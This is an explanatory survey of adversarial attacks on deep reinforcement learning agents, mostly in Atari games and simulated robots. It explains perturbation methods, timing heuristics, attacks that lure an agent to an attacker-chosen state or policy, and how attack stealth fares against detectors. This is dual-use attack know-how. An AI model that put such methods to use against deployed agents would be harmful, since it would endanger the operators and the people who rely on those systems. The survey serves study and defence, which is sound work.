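# Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents and the Trade-off Between Damage and Detectability

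## What is attacked, and what counts as damage, efficiency and stealth

In deep reinforcement learning, a software agent learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions, using a neural network to turn each observation into an action. Researchers have used it to play Atari video games and Go, control robots and steer simulated cars. In 2017 two groups showed that small, calculated changes to the input can make trained agents choose badly, a weakness they share with image classifiers. An attacker usually wants the agent to collect less reward, and often wants nobody to notice. These aims conflict, and much of the research since then concerns how far an attacker can achieve both. Nearly all the evidence comes from games and simulated machines.

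The trained agent under attack is the victim. The attacker is whoever alters the victim's observations, actions, training data or opponents.

### The victim

The standard model of the victim's situation is the Markov decision process, which Ilahi, Usama and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe in terms of states, actions, rewards and the dynamics of the system. At time step $t$ the environment is in a state $s_t$. The agent takes an action $a_t$ and receives a reward $r_t$, and the environment moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the current state and action. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, $\pi$. One run from start to finish, such as a game of Pong, is an episode, and the return is the sum of the rewards in it:

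$$R = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_t$$

A discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 makes later rewards count for less; with $\gamma = 1$ the return is the plain total.

Two further quantities matter to an attacker. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the agent's expected return from state $s$ onward, and the action-value function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is its expected return if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy. If an attacker forces a single worse action and then leaves the victim alone, the victim's expected return falls by the difference in $Q$ between the action it would have taken and the forced one.

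Four training algorithms produced most of the victims in the early papers:

- DQN (deep Q-network) estimates $Q$ for every available action and takes the action with the highest estimate.
- A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic) trains a policy network with the help of an estimate of $V$, using many copies of the agent in parallel.
- DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) outputs one action from a continuous range, such as a steering angle.
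- PPO, from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), improves the policy in limited steps by removing the incentive to change an action's probability too much in one update.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a network gives the wrong output. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers an explanation of why slight changes are enough. A single linear unit multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker shifts every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum increases by $\epsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ is the average size of a weight. No input changes by more than $\epsilon$, but the change in the sum grows with $n$.

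The usual Atari victim takes in four screens of 84 by 84 pixels, so $n$ is 28,224, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose every weight has size 0.1 and the attacker shifts each pixel by 0.001, about a quarter of one grey level in an 8-bit image, in whichever direction lowers the sum. The sum falls by 0.001 × 0.1 × 28,224, or about 2.8. If the sum was the victim's score for "up" minus its score for "down", and it started at 2, the victim now chooses "down". Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the sum by only about 0.017.

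Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that they are close enough for the same trick to work. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) treats the network as linear around the current input:

$$\eta = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $\theta$ the network's weights, $y$ the correct output and $J$ the loss that training is meant to reduce. For each pixel, the gradient gives the direction that raises the loss, and the method moves the pixel by $\epsilon$ in that direction. One backward pass through the network yields the whole perturbation $\eta$.

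In this form FGSM pushes the network away from an answer without choosing what replaces it. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, fix the wrong answer $t$ in advance and search for the smallest change $\delta$ that produces it:

$$\text{minimise } \|\delta\|_p + c \cdot f(x+\delta), \quad x + \delta \in [0,1]^n$$

The function $f$ measures how far the score for $t$ is below the highest score among the other outputs, and it is zero once $t$ scores at least as high. The constant $c$ sets the balance between success and a small change, and a binary search looks for the smallest $c$ that still works. The norm $\|\cdot\|_p$ measures the size of the change. $L_0$ counts the altered pixels, $L_2$ is Euclidean distance, and $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any one pixel. Carlini and Wagner's method succeeded on every image they tried, even against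 a defence that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. It is far slower than FGSM. In one set of tests, they tried 20 values of $c$ per image, with 10,000 gradient steps for each. An attacker who needs one particular wrong action, rather than any wrong action, may accept the extra computation.

### Where an attacker can intervene, and what it may know

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list five targets: the environment, observations, rewards, actions and policies. Attackers have four main methods. An observation attack changes what the victim sees but leaves the environment's true state and rules unchanged. An action attack changes the victim's chosen action before it reaches the environment. Tampering with data or rewards during training can plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that causes bad behaviour later. A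 hostile opponent makes legal moves in a shared environment that lead the victim to blunder, without altering any signal. Observation attacks came first and have the largest literature; *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) lists backdoors and hostile agents among the later lines of work.

The attacker's knowledge matters as much as its point of entry. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (Shenghong He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the common division between white-box and black-box attackers. A white-box attacker knows the victim's network, parameters and training algorithm. A black-box attacker knows none of these, but it can still use the clean environment to train a substitute agent, which it then attacks. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the attacker might train a DQN agent as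 the substitute for an unknown PPO victim.

Papers differ in how much they assume the attacker knows. One of the black-box attackers in the first study, from 2017, knew the victim's training algorithm, settings and network architecture, and lacked only the random starting weights. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Xiaolin Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) goes further and gives its attacker the policy, every defence in use and the true state in real time. The same reported damage can therefore represent quite different threats. Even the weaker attackers usually have a copy of the environment to practise on, which is easy to get for an Atari game but probably not for a power grid.

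### The first attack

Sandy Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, applied FGSM to every observation. The agents they attacked played four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders) and had been trained with DQN, A3C or TRPO. For each game and algorithm, they trained five policies from different random starts, kept at most the best three, and averaged the undiscounted return over ten episodes.

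FGSM needs a correct answer to push the victim away from, and a video game does not provide one. Huang et al. assumed that a well-trained victim is usually right, so they used its preferred action as the correct answer. DQN always picks the action with the highest $Q$, so a tiny change to most inputs does not change its output, and the gradient is zero. Huang et al. therefore converted the $Q$-values into probabilities when computing the perturbation, but the victim still picked the action with the highest $Q$.

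They compared three kinds of perturbation budget, the largest change allowed to one observation. Under the $L_\infty$ budget, every pixel may change by up to $\epsilon$. The $L_2$ budget limits the Euclidean size of the change. The $L_1$ budget limits the total change and lets the attacker concentrate it on the pixels that matter most. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and 28,224 inputs, that total is about 28, enough to turn 28 pixels from black to white.

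In many cases the $L_\infty$ attack with $\epsilon = 0.001$ cut the victim's return by 50% or more. The altered screens are identical to the originals once converted to 8-bit images, so the change is invisible. It would also be lost in an ordinary image file, so the attacker has to change the numbers inside the victim's software, after the conversion from pixels. At equal $\epsilon$ the $L_1$ attack did the most damage, but its changes were easy to see. In one Pong example the best perturbation was a fake ball, drawn lower than the real one. DQN victims were more vulnerable than the others, especially to $L_\infty$ attacks on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders.

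Perturbations did less damage when they were computed on a substitute, and even less when the substitute was trained with a different algorithm. In most games they still lowered the return significantly. For the $L_1$ attack, switching to a substitute trained with another algorithm reduced the damage very little in most combinations of game and algorithm.

These were small, undefended networks from early 2017. Researchers have since trained agents to withstand such perturbations, and have also built stronger attacks. In 2026, He and colleagues still reported large losses of return on Atari, simulated robots and a football game.

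### Why an episode is not a pile of pictures

In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Yen-Chen Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) named this the uniform attack, because it perturbs the observation at every time step, and called it preliminary. It treats the observations in an episode as unrelated images. An attack on a classifier succeeds when the label is wrong, but a wrong action by an agent may not reduce its return. In Pong, an agent that moves the paddle the wrong way while the ball is at the far side has plenty of time to recover, whereas the same error just before the ball arrives loses the point. Damage should therefore be measured by lost return, since the number of wrong actions is a poor guide to it.

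This turns timing into part of the attack. Lin and colleagues write the attacker's problem as

$$\min_{b,\,\delta} \; R_1(s_1 + b_1\delta_1, \dots, s_L + b_L\delta_L), \quad b_t \in \{0,1\}, \quad \sum_t b_t \le \Gamma$$

where $R_1$ is the expected return from the first step, $b_t$ records whether the attacker strikes at step $t$, and $\Gamma$ caps the number of strikes. Without the cap, an episode of $L$ steps offers $2^L$ schedules. For 400 steps that is about $10^{120}$, and each schedule still leaves open which perturbation to use at each strike. Nor can the attacker record one clean game and grade its steps separately, since every action the victim takes changes what it will observe next. The uniform attack is the single schedule in which every $b_t$ equals 1.

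Solving the problem exactly is infeasible, so published attacks use heuristics. Lin et al. attacked only when the victim most strongly preferred one action over another. This did as much damage as attacking at every step, while attacking an average of 25% of the steps.

### Damage and efficiency

Damage is the fall in the victim's return that the attack causes. Comparing it across tasks takes care because scores have different scales, and a percentage fall means little on a scale that crosses zero, such as Pong's, which runs from −21 to 21. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) normalises the fall using the victim's unattacked return and the strongest attack in the comparison. It also reports a second figure that counts the damage as zero in every episode where the victim's detector raises an alarm, as if the alarm ended the attack. The second figure is more useful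 when the victim is monitoring for attacks, but most papers do not report it.

Efficiency includes the attack rate, which is the share of an episode's time steps at which the attacker intervenes, and the computation needed for each perturbation. FGSM needs one backward pass, a Carlini-Wagner search takes thousands of steps, and the attack of He and colleagues needs a single forward pass through a network trained beforehand. A simulator can be paused while the attacker computes a perturbation, but a moving car can't, so computation time could rule out some attacks that perform very well in simulation.

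The remaining measure of efficiency is how much training the attacker needs, which the other two can obscure. In *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Jianwen Sun, Zhang and colleagues needed at most five attacked steps to break victims on four simulated control tasks, where a step lasts about 4 milliseconds, but they first trained each attacker on 8 million frames.

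### Four meanings of stealth

Nearly every paper on these attacks claims stealth, but the word covers at least four different properties.

The oldest measure of stealth is the size of the change at each step, measured by a norm. It is easy to compute and enforce, but it only approximates what a viewer would notice. Carlini and Wagner warned that no such distance matches human perception perfectly, and Xiaolin Sun and colleagues show that it can be a poor guide. In a driving simulator, a standard attack that changed each pixel by up to 15 of 255 grey levels covered the road scene in visible noise but did not remove the pedestrians. Their own attack does not limit the norm, and it removes the pedestrians to leave a clean, plausible picture of an empty crossing.

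Stealth can also mean attacking few steps. Lin et al. and Jianwen Sun et al. both argue that an attacker who strikes rarely is harder to catch. This is a reasonable guess, but neither group tested it with a detector. The uniform attack on Atari shows that the first two meanings of stealth are independent, because its changes can be too small to see even though it attacks every step.

A stricter test of stealth is whether a detector accepts the observations. Measuring this requires both the detection rate (the share of attacked episodes or observations that the detector flags) and the false-alarm rate (the share of clean ones that it flags), since a detector that flags everything catches every attack. Franzmeyer and colleagues gave victims on four control tasks a detector trained on normal behaviour and set its false-alarm rate to 3%. With a fairly large perturbation budget, the detector flagged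 the earlier attacks they tested close to 100% of the time. Those attacks did more damage than the paper's own when detection was ignored, but almost none when flagged episodes counted as zero damage.

Finally, an attack can be stealthy in the sense that people don't notice it. In the same study, ten people watched an introductory video of CartPole or a swinging pendulum, then a mixture of attacked and unattacked runs, and judged whether each run showed the same system as the introduction. They identified the earlier attacks with high accuracy. Ten people and two toy systems provide thin evidence, but few papers run any such test. Many compute visual similarity scores instead.

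The same name can also cover different meanings of stealth. Franzmeyer's group require the whole sequence of observations and actions to stay statistically close to a normal one, measured by the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. *CIVA* (2026), a paper on agents that act through a learned visual model of their world, includes a version of the same attack under the same label, "Illusory". Its objective penalizes the distance between each altered frame and a prediction of the clean one, with a weight $\lambda$ that trades attack strength against stealth. Raising $\lambda$ makes each frame look more like the predicted one, but does not necessarily make the whole episode statistically normal.

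## Choosing the moment and luring the agent: the two tactics of Lin et al.

Lin and colleagues' optimisation problem combines binary attack variables $b_t$ with continuous perturbations $\delta_t$, which makes it a mixed-integer programme. Such problems are often hard to solve, and this one is harder still because each attack changes what the victim sees afterwards.

Lin and colleagues split the problem into two smaller questions, when to attack and how to attack, rather than trying to solve it directly. They answered each with a rule of thumb that needs only the victim's output at the current step, and called this the strategically-timed attack. Their second tactic, the enchanting attack, aims to bring the victim to a state chosen by the attacker.

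### When to strike

An A3C victim has a policy network that gives each action a probability. The attacker computes the gap between the largest and the smallest:

$$c(s_t) = \max_{a} \pi(s_t, a) - \min_{a} \pi(s_t, a)$$

The strategically-timed attack strikes when $c(s_t) \ge \beta$, where $\beta$ is a threshold fixed in advance. The reasoning is that a well-trained victim gives its actions similar probabilities when the choice hardly matters, and strongly favors one action when a mistake would reduce its reward.

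In a simplified Pong with three actions (up, stay and down), the victim's probabilities might be 0.92, 0.06 and 0.02 as the ball arrives near the top of the screen, so $c = 0.90$. When the ball is at the far side, they might be 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31, so $c = 0.05$. An attacker with $\beta = 0.5$ attacks in the first case and waits in the second. Lin et al. show a similar contrast in actual Pong. A perturbation at step 84 of a game turned "up" into "down" and the victim missed the ball, while one at step 25 made no difference to the score.

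Once the attacker decides to attack, it uses the Carlini-Wagner method to make the victim choose its least preferred action. In the example, the victim would move down, whereas an attacker that accepted any wrong action might only get it to stay put.

The rule takes little extra computation, since the victim computes these probabilities anyway, but it is crude. It uses the threshold $\beta$ in place of the cap $\Gamma$ but doesn't enforce the cap, so an attacker limited to 50 strikes has to find a suitable $\beta$ by trial and may still exceed the limit in an unusual episode. The probabilities also don't measure how much damage each action would do. Suppose two actions are equally good and the third is fatal, with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Then $c$ is 0.47, and an attacker with $\beta = 0.5$ misses a chance to end the game. Something similar can happen in the real Pong. Kos and Song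 (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, point out that the game offers six actions but only three distinct effects. A victim that is sure about moving up could put 0.46 on each of two identical "up" actions, and $c$ would then stay below 0.5 even at the most critical moment of the rally.

### The trouble with Q-values

A DQN victim has no probabilities, only an estimated return $Q$ for each action. Lin and colleagues convert these with the softmax function and then take the gap as before:

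$$c(s_t) = \max_a p(a) - \min_a p(a), \qquad p(a) = \frac{e^{Q(s_t,a)/T}}{\sum_{k} e^{Q(s_t,a_k)/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ controls how sharply differences in $Q$ show up as differences in probability. They set it to 1 in every experiment.

This makes $c$ depend on the units of the reward. With Q-values of 2.0, 1.9 and 1.8, the probabilities are about 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30, and $c$ is about 0.07. If the game awarded 100 times as many points for everything, the Q-values would be 200, 190 and 180, and $c$ would be above 0.9999. The victim would rank its actions exactly as before and stand to lose the same share of its return, but the attacker would now treat this step as critical instead of ignoring it.

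Adjusting $\beta$ does not fix this. Consider a second state with Q-values of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.0, where the worst action loses ten times as much return as in the first. At the original scale, its $c$ is about 0.58, so a threshold of 0.3 separates the two states. After the multiplication, both gaps are practically 1, and no usable threshold can separate them. The attacker has to scale $T$ along with the rewards. Atari agents usually train on rewards clipped to between −1 and 1, which limits the problem there, but an attacker who applied the formula to a task with raw scores or physical quantities as rewards would not have this protection.

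For a DQN victim, the difference in $Q$ between the best and worst actions already estimates how much return the agent would lose from one forced mistake, in the same units as the reward. Converting the $Q$-values to probabilities therefore isn't strictly necessary.

### Five games, one step in four

Lin and colleagues tested the attack on DQN and A3C victims in Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Seaquest, Q*bert and Chopper Command. They stopped the Carlini-Wagner search once the $L_\infty$ size of the change fell below 0.007, which is less than two of the 255 grey levels. For each victim, they tried a range of thresholds and recorded the attack rate and return at each one. A threshold of zero means attacking at every step, so the range includes the uniform attack.

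The timed attack matched the uniform attack with an average attack rate of 25%. This is a real reduction, but the attacks are still frequent. An Atari agent normally makes 15 decisions per second, so the attacker alters almost four observations every second.

DQN victims lost more than A3C victims in every game except Pong. Lin and colleagues note that A3C usually plays Atari better, and suggest that stronger agents may be more robust, as an earlier study had found for image classifiers. The evidence for this is weak because the two algorithms differ in much more than playing strength. The attacker also computes $c$ differently for each, so attacks at a rate of 25% may fall at different kinds of moment. The victims were also undefended and date from 2017. Jianwen Sun and colleagues reran the attack in 2020 to compare it with their own attacks of one to five steps.

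A more basic limitation is that the experiment has no comparison with random timing. The preference gap may identify the moments that matter, or the uniform attack may be so wasteful that striking at a random quarter of the steps would have done just as well.

### Kos and Song's schedules

Kos and Song, who were working on the problem at about the same time, did make a comparison of this sort, though only for one game. Their victim was an A3C agent that played Pong from screens of 42 by 42 pixels. They used FGSM with $\epsilon = 0.001$ and tried three ways of doing less work than the uniform attack:

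- perturb every tenth frame and leave the nine in between alone;
- compute a new perturbation every tenth frame, and add the same one to the frames in between;
- perturb a frame only when the victim's own value estimate for the clean frame exceeds 1.4.

Perturbing every tenth frame did little harm. The attack guided by the value estimate was very effective, although it used about the same number of perturbations per episode (120, compared with 125), so the difference must come mainly from timing. This is modest evidence because it covers only one game and one threshold, but the 25% result lacks such a comparison.

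Value estimates and preference gaps select different moments to attack. In Pong, the value estimate peaks when the victim is close to winning a point, which is why Kos and Song used it to time their attacks. But if the ball has already passed the opponent's paddle, the victim will score whatever it does, so an attack would be wasted and the preference gap should be small. A victim that must move up at once to avoid losing a point has a low value and a large gap, so an attacker would strike under the gap rule but not under the value rule.

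Reusing perturbations did as much damage as computing a new one for every frame, which means that a perturbation computed for one Pong screen still works on the next several. Reuse cuts the attacker's computation by a factor of ten, which helps an attacker who is short of time. It still perturbs every frame, though, so it doesn't help an attacker who wants to attack only a few frames.

Later work builds on both kinds of schedule. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use a learned model of their environment, includes strikes at every $n$th frame. These agents carry a memory from step to step, so one corrupted frame might continue to do harm. Some attackers now estimate the loss directly. In *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which concerns teams of agents, the attacker predicts the total fall in Q-values over an initial strike and several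 follow-up steps. It then draws its strike times at random, giving higher odds to those with larger predicted falls. Unlike $c$, this method accounts for what happens after the strike, but it requires a planner.

### Luring the victim to a chosen state

The enchanting attack has a more specific goal than lowering the return. The attacker picks a target state $s_g$ and tries to make the victim reach it $H$ steps from now. Lin and colleagues give the example of an attacker who wants a self-driving car to hit a particular obstacle.

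They again divide the problem in two. First they pretend that the attacker controls the victim directly, and work out which actions would lead to the target. Then they look for perturbations that make the victim take those actions. At each step the attack runs as follows.

1. **Prediction.** A video prediction model $M$ takes the current screen and a list of $H$ actions and produces a guess at the final screen, $s^M_{t+H} = M(s_t, A_{t:t+H})$. The attacker trains it on recorded play, without any knowledge of the victim's network.
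2. **Planning.** The attacker samples 2,000 action sequences of length $H$, runs each through the model, and ranks them by the Euclidean distance between the predicted final screen and the target. It keeps the best 400, adjusts its sampling probabilities to match them, and samples again. After five rounds it takes the sequence that ends closest to the target. This is the cross-entropy method, a standard tool for searching spaces that are too big to enumerate.
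3. **Perturbation.** The attacker uses the Carlini-Wagner method to make the victim choose the first action of the plan.
4. **Replanning.** The victim acts and the game moves on. The attacker discards the rest of the plan and starts again from the new state, so that one failed perturbation does not ruin everything after it.

Suppose the agent has three actions in the planning step's model. There are about $10^{19}$ possible sequences of length 40, too many to check. In the first round, the attacker draws every action with probability 1/3 at every position. If 240 of the best 400 sequences begin with "left", the attacker draws "left" for the first position with probability 0.6 in the second round. Over five rounds, the samples concentrate around sequences that seem to work.

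All this takes a lot of computation. The attacker examines 10,000 imagined sequences to choose one action. With $H = 40$ and a model that predicts one frame at a time, the attacker must predict 400,000 frames and then run a Carlini-Wagner search. If the victim makes 15 decisions per second, the attacker has about 67 milliseconds to do this.

### How well the lure worked

Lin and colleagues generated targets at random to avoid choosing convenient ones by hand. They let the victim play for a while, saved the game, and then played $H$ random actions. The resulting screen became the target. They restored the saved game, ran the attack, and counted it as a success if the Euclidean distance between the final screen and the target, normalised by image resolution, was within 1. They started from ten points spread through the episode and tried values of $H$ from 1 to 120.

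In three of the five games, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time for targets up to about 40 steps away, which is a little under three seconds of play. It worked less well in Seaquest and Chopper Command because both games contain several enemies that appear and move at random, so the attacker planned using a video model that predicted badly. The weaker results were not due to the victim's robustness, and a better video model might improve them, at least where the randomness is limited.

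The 70% figure is hard to interpret. The random actions guarantee that the target is reachable in exactly $H$ steps, which a real attacker's target might not be. A more serious problem is that most of an Atari screen is background, so two Pong screens can be nearly identical pixel by pixel while the ball, the only thing that matters, is in different places. Lin and colleagues do not report how often a victim left to play on without any attack would end up within the tolerance by chance, which would have been a useful control. They also do not report how much return the lured victims lost, so this experiment does not measure damage.

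### Fewer strikes, and louder ones

The enchanting attack perturbs every observation in its window, 40 in a row if the target is 40 steps away, so it lacks any stealth that comes from attacking rarely. Lin and colleagues tested neither this attack nor the timed attack against a detector.

Cutting the attack rate to 25% could help an attacker evade a weak detector, but would make almost no difference against a decent one. Suppose a detector checks each observation independently and flags an attacked one with a probability of 1%. Over an episode of 400 steps, the probability of at least one alarm is 98% for the uniform attack, 63% for the timed attack, which strikes 100 times, and 33% for a 40-step lure. If the detector instead flags 10% of attacked observations, the uniform and timed attacks are both practically certain to trigger it, and the lure has a 98.5% chance of doing so. Against this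 detector, an attacker would have to get down to about five strikes to have a better than even chance of avoiding detection.

The individual strikes of a timed attack may also be unusually easy to detect. Later in 2017, Lin, Liu and colleagues used frame prediction for defence in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*. Their detector predicts the current frame from earlier ones, passes both the predicted and the observed frame through the victim's policy, and adds up the absolute differences between the two sets of action probabilities. It raises an alarm if the total is large.

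In a successful strike, that total is at least as large as the preference gap $c$, because the attacker has to lower the probability of the most preferred action and raise that of the least preferred one until the two are level. In the Pong example, a successful strike as the ball arrives shifts the probabilities by at least 0.90, while a shift of 0.05 may be enough when the ball is far away. The timed attacker strikes only when $c$ is large, so if the predicted frame is accurate, it picks the moments when a successful strike produces the strongest signal.

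Lin, Liu and colleagues did not test this. Their attacker had no knowledge of the detector and attacked either at random on half of the steps or in unbroken runs of 200 frames. *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (2022) later tested a defence against four attacks, including a planner-guided one much like the enchanting attack. It reports that a denoiser trained on two simpler attacks worked surprisingly well against all four.

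### From a target state to a target policy

Most later work on targeted attacks still lures the agent but changes what the attacker specifies. In *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals* (2018), the attacker imposes its own reward function on the victim. A reward function is more general than a target state, since it can assign 1 for reaching that state and 0 otherwise.

Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin (2019), in *CopyCAT*, go further and make the victim follow another policy. They also object that the enchanting attack's Carlini-Wagner search at every step is too slow for a victim that acts in real time. They add that an Atari victim bases each action on its last four frames, which it keeps in memory, so an attacker who alters all four must be able to write to that memory. Their own attacker can read the victim's network but can change only the newest frame before the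 victim receives it.

Their solution is to do all the work beforehand. For each action $a$ the attacker computes one fixed mask $\delta_a$ that should make the victim choose $a$ whatever is on the screen:

$$\max_{\delta_a} \; \mathbb{E}_{o_t}\big[\log \pi(a \mid f(o_t + \delta_a,\, o_{1:t-1}))\big] - \alpha \|\delta_a\|_2, \qquad \|\delta_a\|_\infty < \epsilon$$

Here $o_t$ is the newest frame, $f$ combines it with the earlier ones, and the average runs over 10,000 frames recorded from the victim's normal play. The constant $\alpha$ sets the penalty on masks with a large Euclidean norm. During the attack, the target policy selects an action based on the current state of the game, and the attacker adds the matching mask to the frame. The masks have to stay useful for the whole game, whereas Kos and Song's perturbations had stayed useful for ten frames.

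Hussenot and colleagues attacked DQN agents and took the target policy from Rainbow, a later algorithm that scores higher on the three games tested: Space Invaders, HERO and Air Raid. They could therefore check whether the lure worked over a whole game by seeing if the victim's return rose to Rainbow's level. It did, and the masks made the victim take the target policy's action more than 99% of the time. Under a targeted version of FGSM, also limited to the newest frame, the victim matched at most about 75% of the target policy's actions on Space Invaders and never reached Rainbow's return.

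Even 85% agreement was not enough in one of their settings, which makes sense if a plan depends on several correct actions in a row. If steps are independent, a victim with 85% agreement per step gets ten in a row right only 20% of the time, compared with 90% of the time at 99% agreement.

CopyCAT also exposes a weakness in measuring an attack by lost return. The attacker had almost complete control, yet the victim's return went up. By the usual measure the attack did negative damage, and an operator who watched only the score would have seen an improvement.

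The masks were larger than Lin and colleagues' perturbations. Reliable control needed an $\epsilon$ of at least 0.04, or about ten grey levels, compared with fewer than two for Lin and colleagues. But the change is concentrated. One mask for Space Invaders with $\epsilon = 0.03$ had a Euclidean norm of 0.78, compared with 2.52 for FGSM at the same $\epsilon$. Which attack is stealthier by size therefore depends on the norm. The attacker also adds one of the same few patterns to every frame, which a defender could perhaps detect by looking for repetition. Hussenot and colleagues did not test a detector, but they point out that a victim in the middle of a task often can't stop when an alarm goes off and must keep choosing actions from suspect observations.

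They also tried a black-box version, in which the attacker trained masks on four substitute DQN agents, made 100 candidates for each action, and queried the victim to find the best ones. On Air Raid this worked less well than the white-box attack, and they call the result preliminary. *SEBA* (2025) reports better progress without access to the network. Its attacker pushes one component of a victim's continuous action, such as the force at one joint, into a chosen range, and succeeds considerably more often than PGD, an iterative relative of FGSM.

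An attacker may be able to leave the observations alone and alter the victim's actions instead. In *Query-based Targeted Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2020), the attacker changes those actions before they reach the environment, steering the victim to a goal the attacker chose. Surprisingly, attackers that saw only the victim's actions did better than attackers that also saw its state. The extra information seems to have acted as noise during training.

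### Learning what to aim for

An attacker who aims for a target state or a target policy must first obtain one. Rainbow was available for Atari, but ready-made policies don't exist for every misbehaviour an attacker might want. In *RAT*, Bai, Liu and colleagues (2024) train the target policy as part of the attack. They also reject lost return as a goal, using the example of a robot that collects coins. An attacker who minimises the return will keep the robot away from the coins, but the dangerous outcome is that it walks into a bomb.

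Their attacker starts from comparisons. A teacher looks at pairs of short clips of behaviour and marks which one is closer to what the attacker wants. From these labels the attacker fits a reward function, and an "intention policy" $\pi_\theta$ learns to maximise it by controlling the robot directly. Alongside it, a second network $\pi_\alpha$ learns to perturb the victim's observations so that the victim acts like the intention policy:

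$$\min_{\alpha} \; \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[h(s)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\nu \circ \alpha}(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)\big)\big]$$

The term $\pi_{\nu \circ \alpha}$ is the victim's policy when it receives perturbed observations. The weight $h(s)$, which the attacker also learns, makes some states count more than others. It loosely resembles the preference gap because both identify important moments, but $h$ only guides the attacker's training. Once trained, the attacker perturbs every observation.

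Bai and colleagues tested this on eight tasks from Meta-world, a set of simulated jobs for a robot arm such as opening a window or locking a door. In one scenario, the attacker tried to get an object within 5 cm of a place far from the original goal. In the other, it tried to make the victim do the opposite of its job, such as closing a window instead of opening it. The attack succeeded in an average of about 85% of episodes across the eight tasks in the first scenario and 91% in the second.

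RAT's main rival was SA-RL, an earlier attacker trained by reinforcement learning. When SA-RL had to learn its reward from the same comparisons as RAT, it averaged below 14% in both scenarios. In a fairer test, SA-RL received the true reward for the attacker's task and averaged 63% in the first scenario and 24% in the second. It also beat RAT on two of the eight tasks in the first scenario. RAT's advantage is therefore large for reversing a victim's behaviour and smaller for diverting it.

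Most of the benefit comes from the intention policy. On the drawer-opening task, the attack's success rate fell from 99% to 22% without this policy, but only to 91% without the weights $h$. On one of the four tasks compared, the attack did slightly better without the weights. How the attacker collects its training data mattered more than the weights. The attacker lets the perturbed victim begin an episode and switches to the intention policy at a random moment, so it sees states the victim would rarely reach by itself. Without this mixing, success on the drawer task dropped to 68%.

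A script produced all the labels from the true reward for the target behaviour, although Bai and colleagues describe them as human preferences. The attack needed between 1,000 and 9,000 labels, and people giving that many would make mistakes and get tired. The perturbations may also not have been small. Victim agents in Meta-world receive numbers such as the positions of the hand and the object, and the budget allowed each number to change by up to 0.1. If the positions enter the network in metres, as Meta-world supplies them, the attacker could misreport an object's position by 10 cm, twice the tolerance for success. A second sensor measuring the same position would presumably reveal the difference, although Bai and colleagues call the changes imperceptible.

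### Steering by hand

The most complete takeover so far targets robots that learned by imitating demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning. In *Test-time Adversarial Takeover*, Yin, Chai and colleagues (2026) attack robots that use diffusion policies, which produce a sequence of actions by starting from random noise and gradually removing it. The attacker prepares four patches for the camera image, one each for forward, backward, left and right. A person then steers the robot by pressing keys that switch between them.

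Four researchers operated the controls in three simulated tasks and one with a real wheeled robot. They reached the attacker's target in all 40 trials of every task, while a baseline that tried to match the actions of a target policy failed in all 40. The comparison is less informative than it looks because the baseline got its target actions by showing the victim a scene with the goal moved. The victim had only learned to reach one goal, so it kept heading for the old location. Hussenot and colleagues had avoided this problem by using a separately trained policy.

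A more instructive test used the same set of patches and varied only the steering. When the attacker kept one patch on for 150 steps, the victim drifted further and further off course. When a person watched and switched patches to correct it, the drift stayed small. Lin and colleagues had built the same kind of correction into the enchanting attack, which replans after every step. Their attack uses a video model and 10,000 imagined sequences, while Yin and colleagues rely on a person who watches the victim and steers with four keys.

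Each patch used in this takeover covers a quarter of the image and can change a pixel by up to 64 of 255 levels, so anyone who looked at the camera feed would see it. In the simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block, a patch covering only 11% of the image still moved the victim in the intended direction 94% of the time, but the operators found it hard to complete the task with anything smaller than the full-sized patch.

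## Attacking in one to five steps: the critical point and antagonist attacks

An attacker who steers a victim through a whole episode has to keep altering the victim's observations. In 2020, Jianwen Sun and colleagues instead studied how few altered observations are enough to ruin an episode. Their formulation is almost the same as the one Lin and colleagues gave in 2017, except that it discounts the rewards. But they want $N$, the maximum number of altered observations, to be far smaller than the length of the episode, and they never allow more than five.

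They object that the timed attack's preference gap depends only on the victim's output at the current step, so the attacker can't use it to tell a mistake the victim will correct from one it can't. The timed attack also needs a score for each action in a fixed list, which a victim that outputs a steering angle doesn't provide, and the attacker can't set the number of strikes in advance. The enchanting attack looks ahead, but its forecasts must be accurate and the victim must take the intended actions for dozens of steps in a row.

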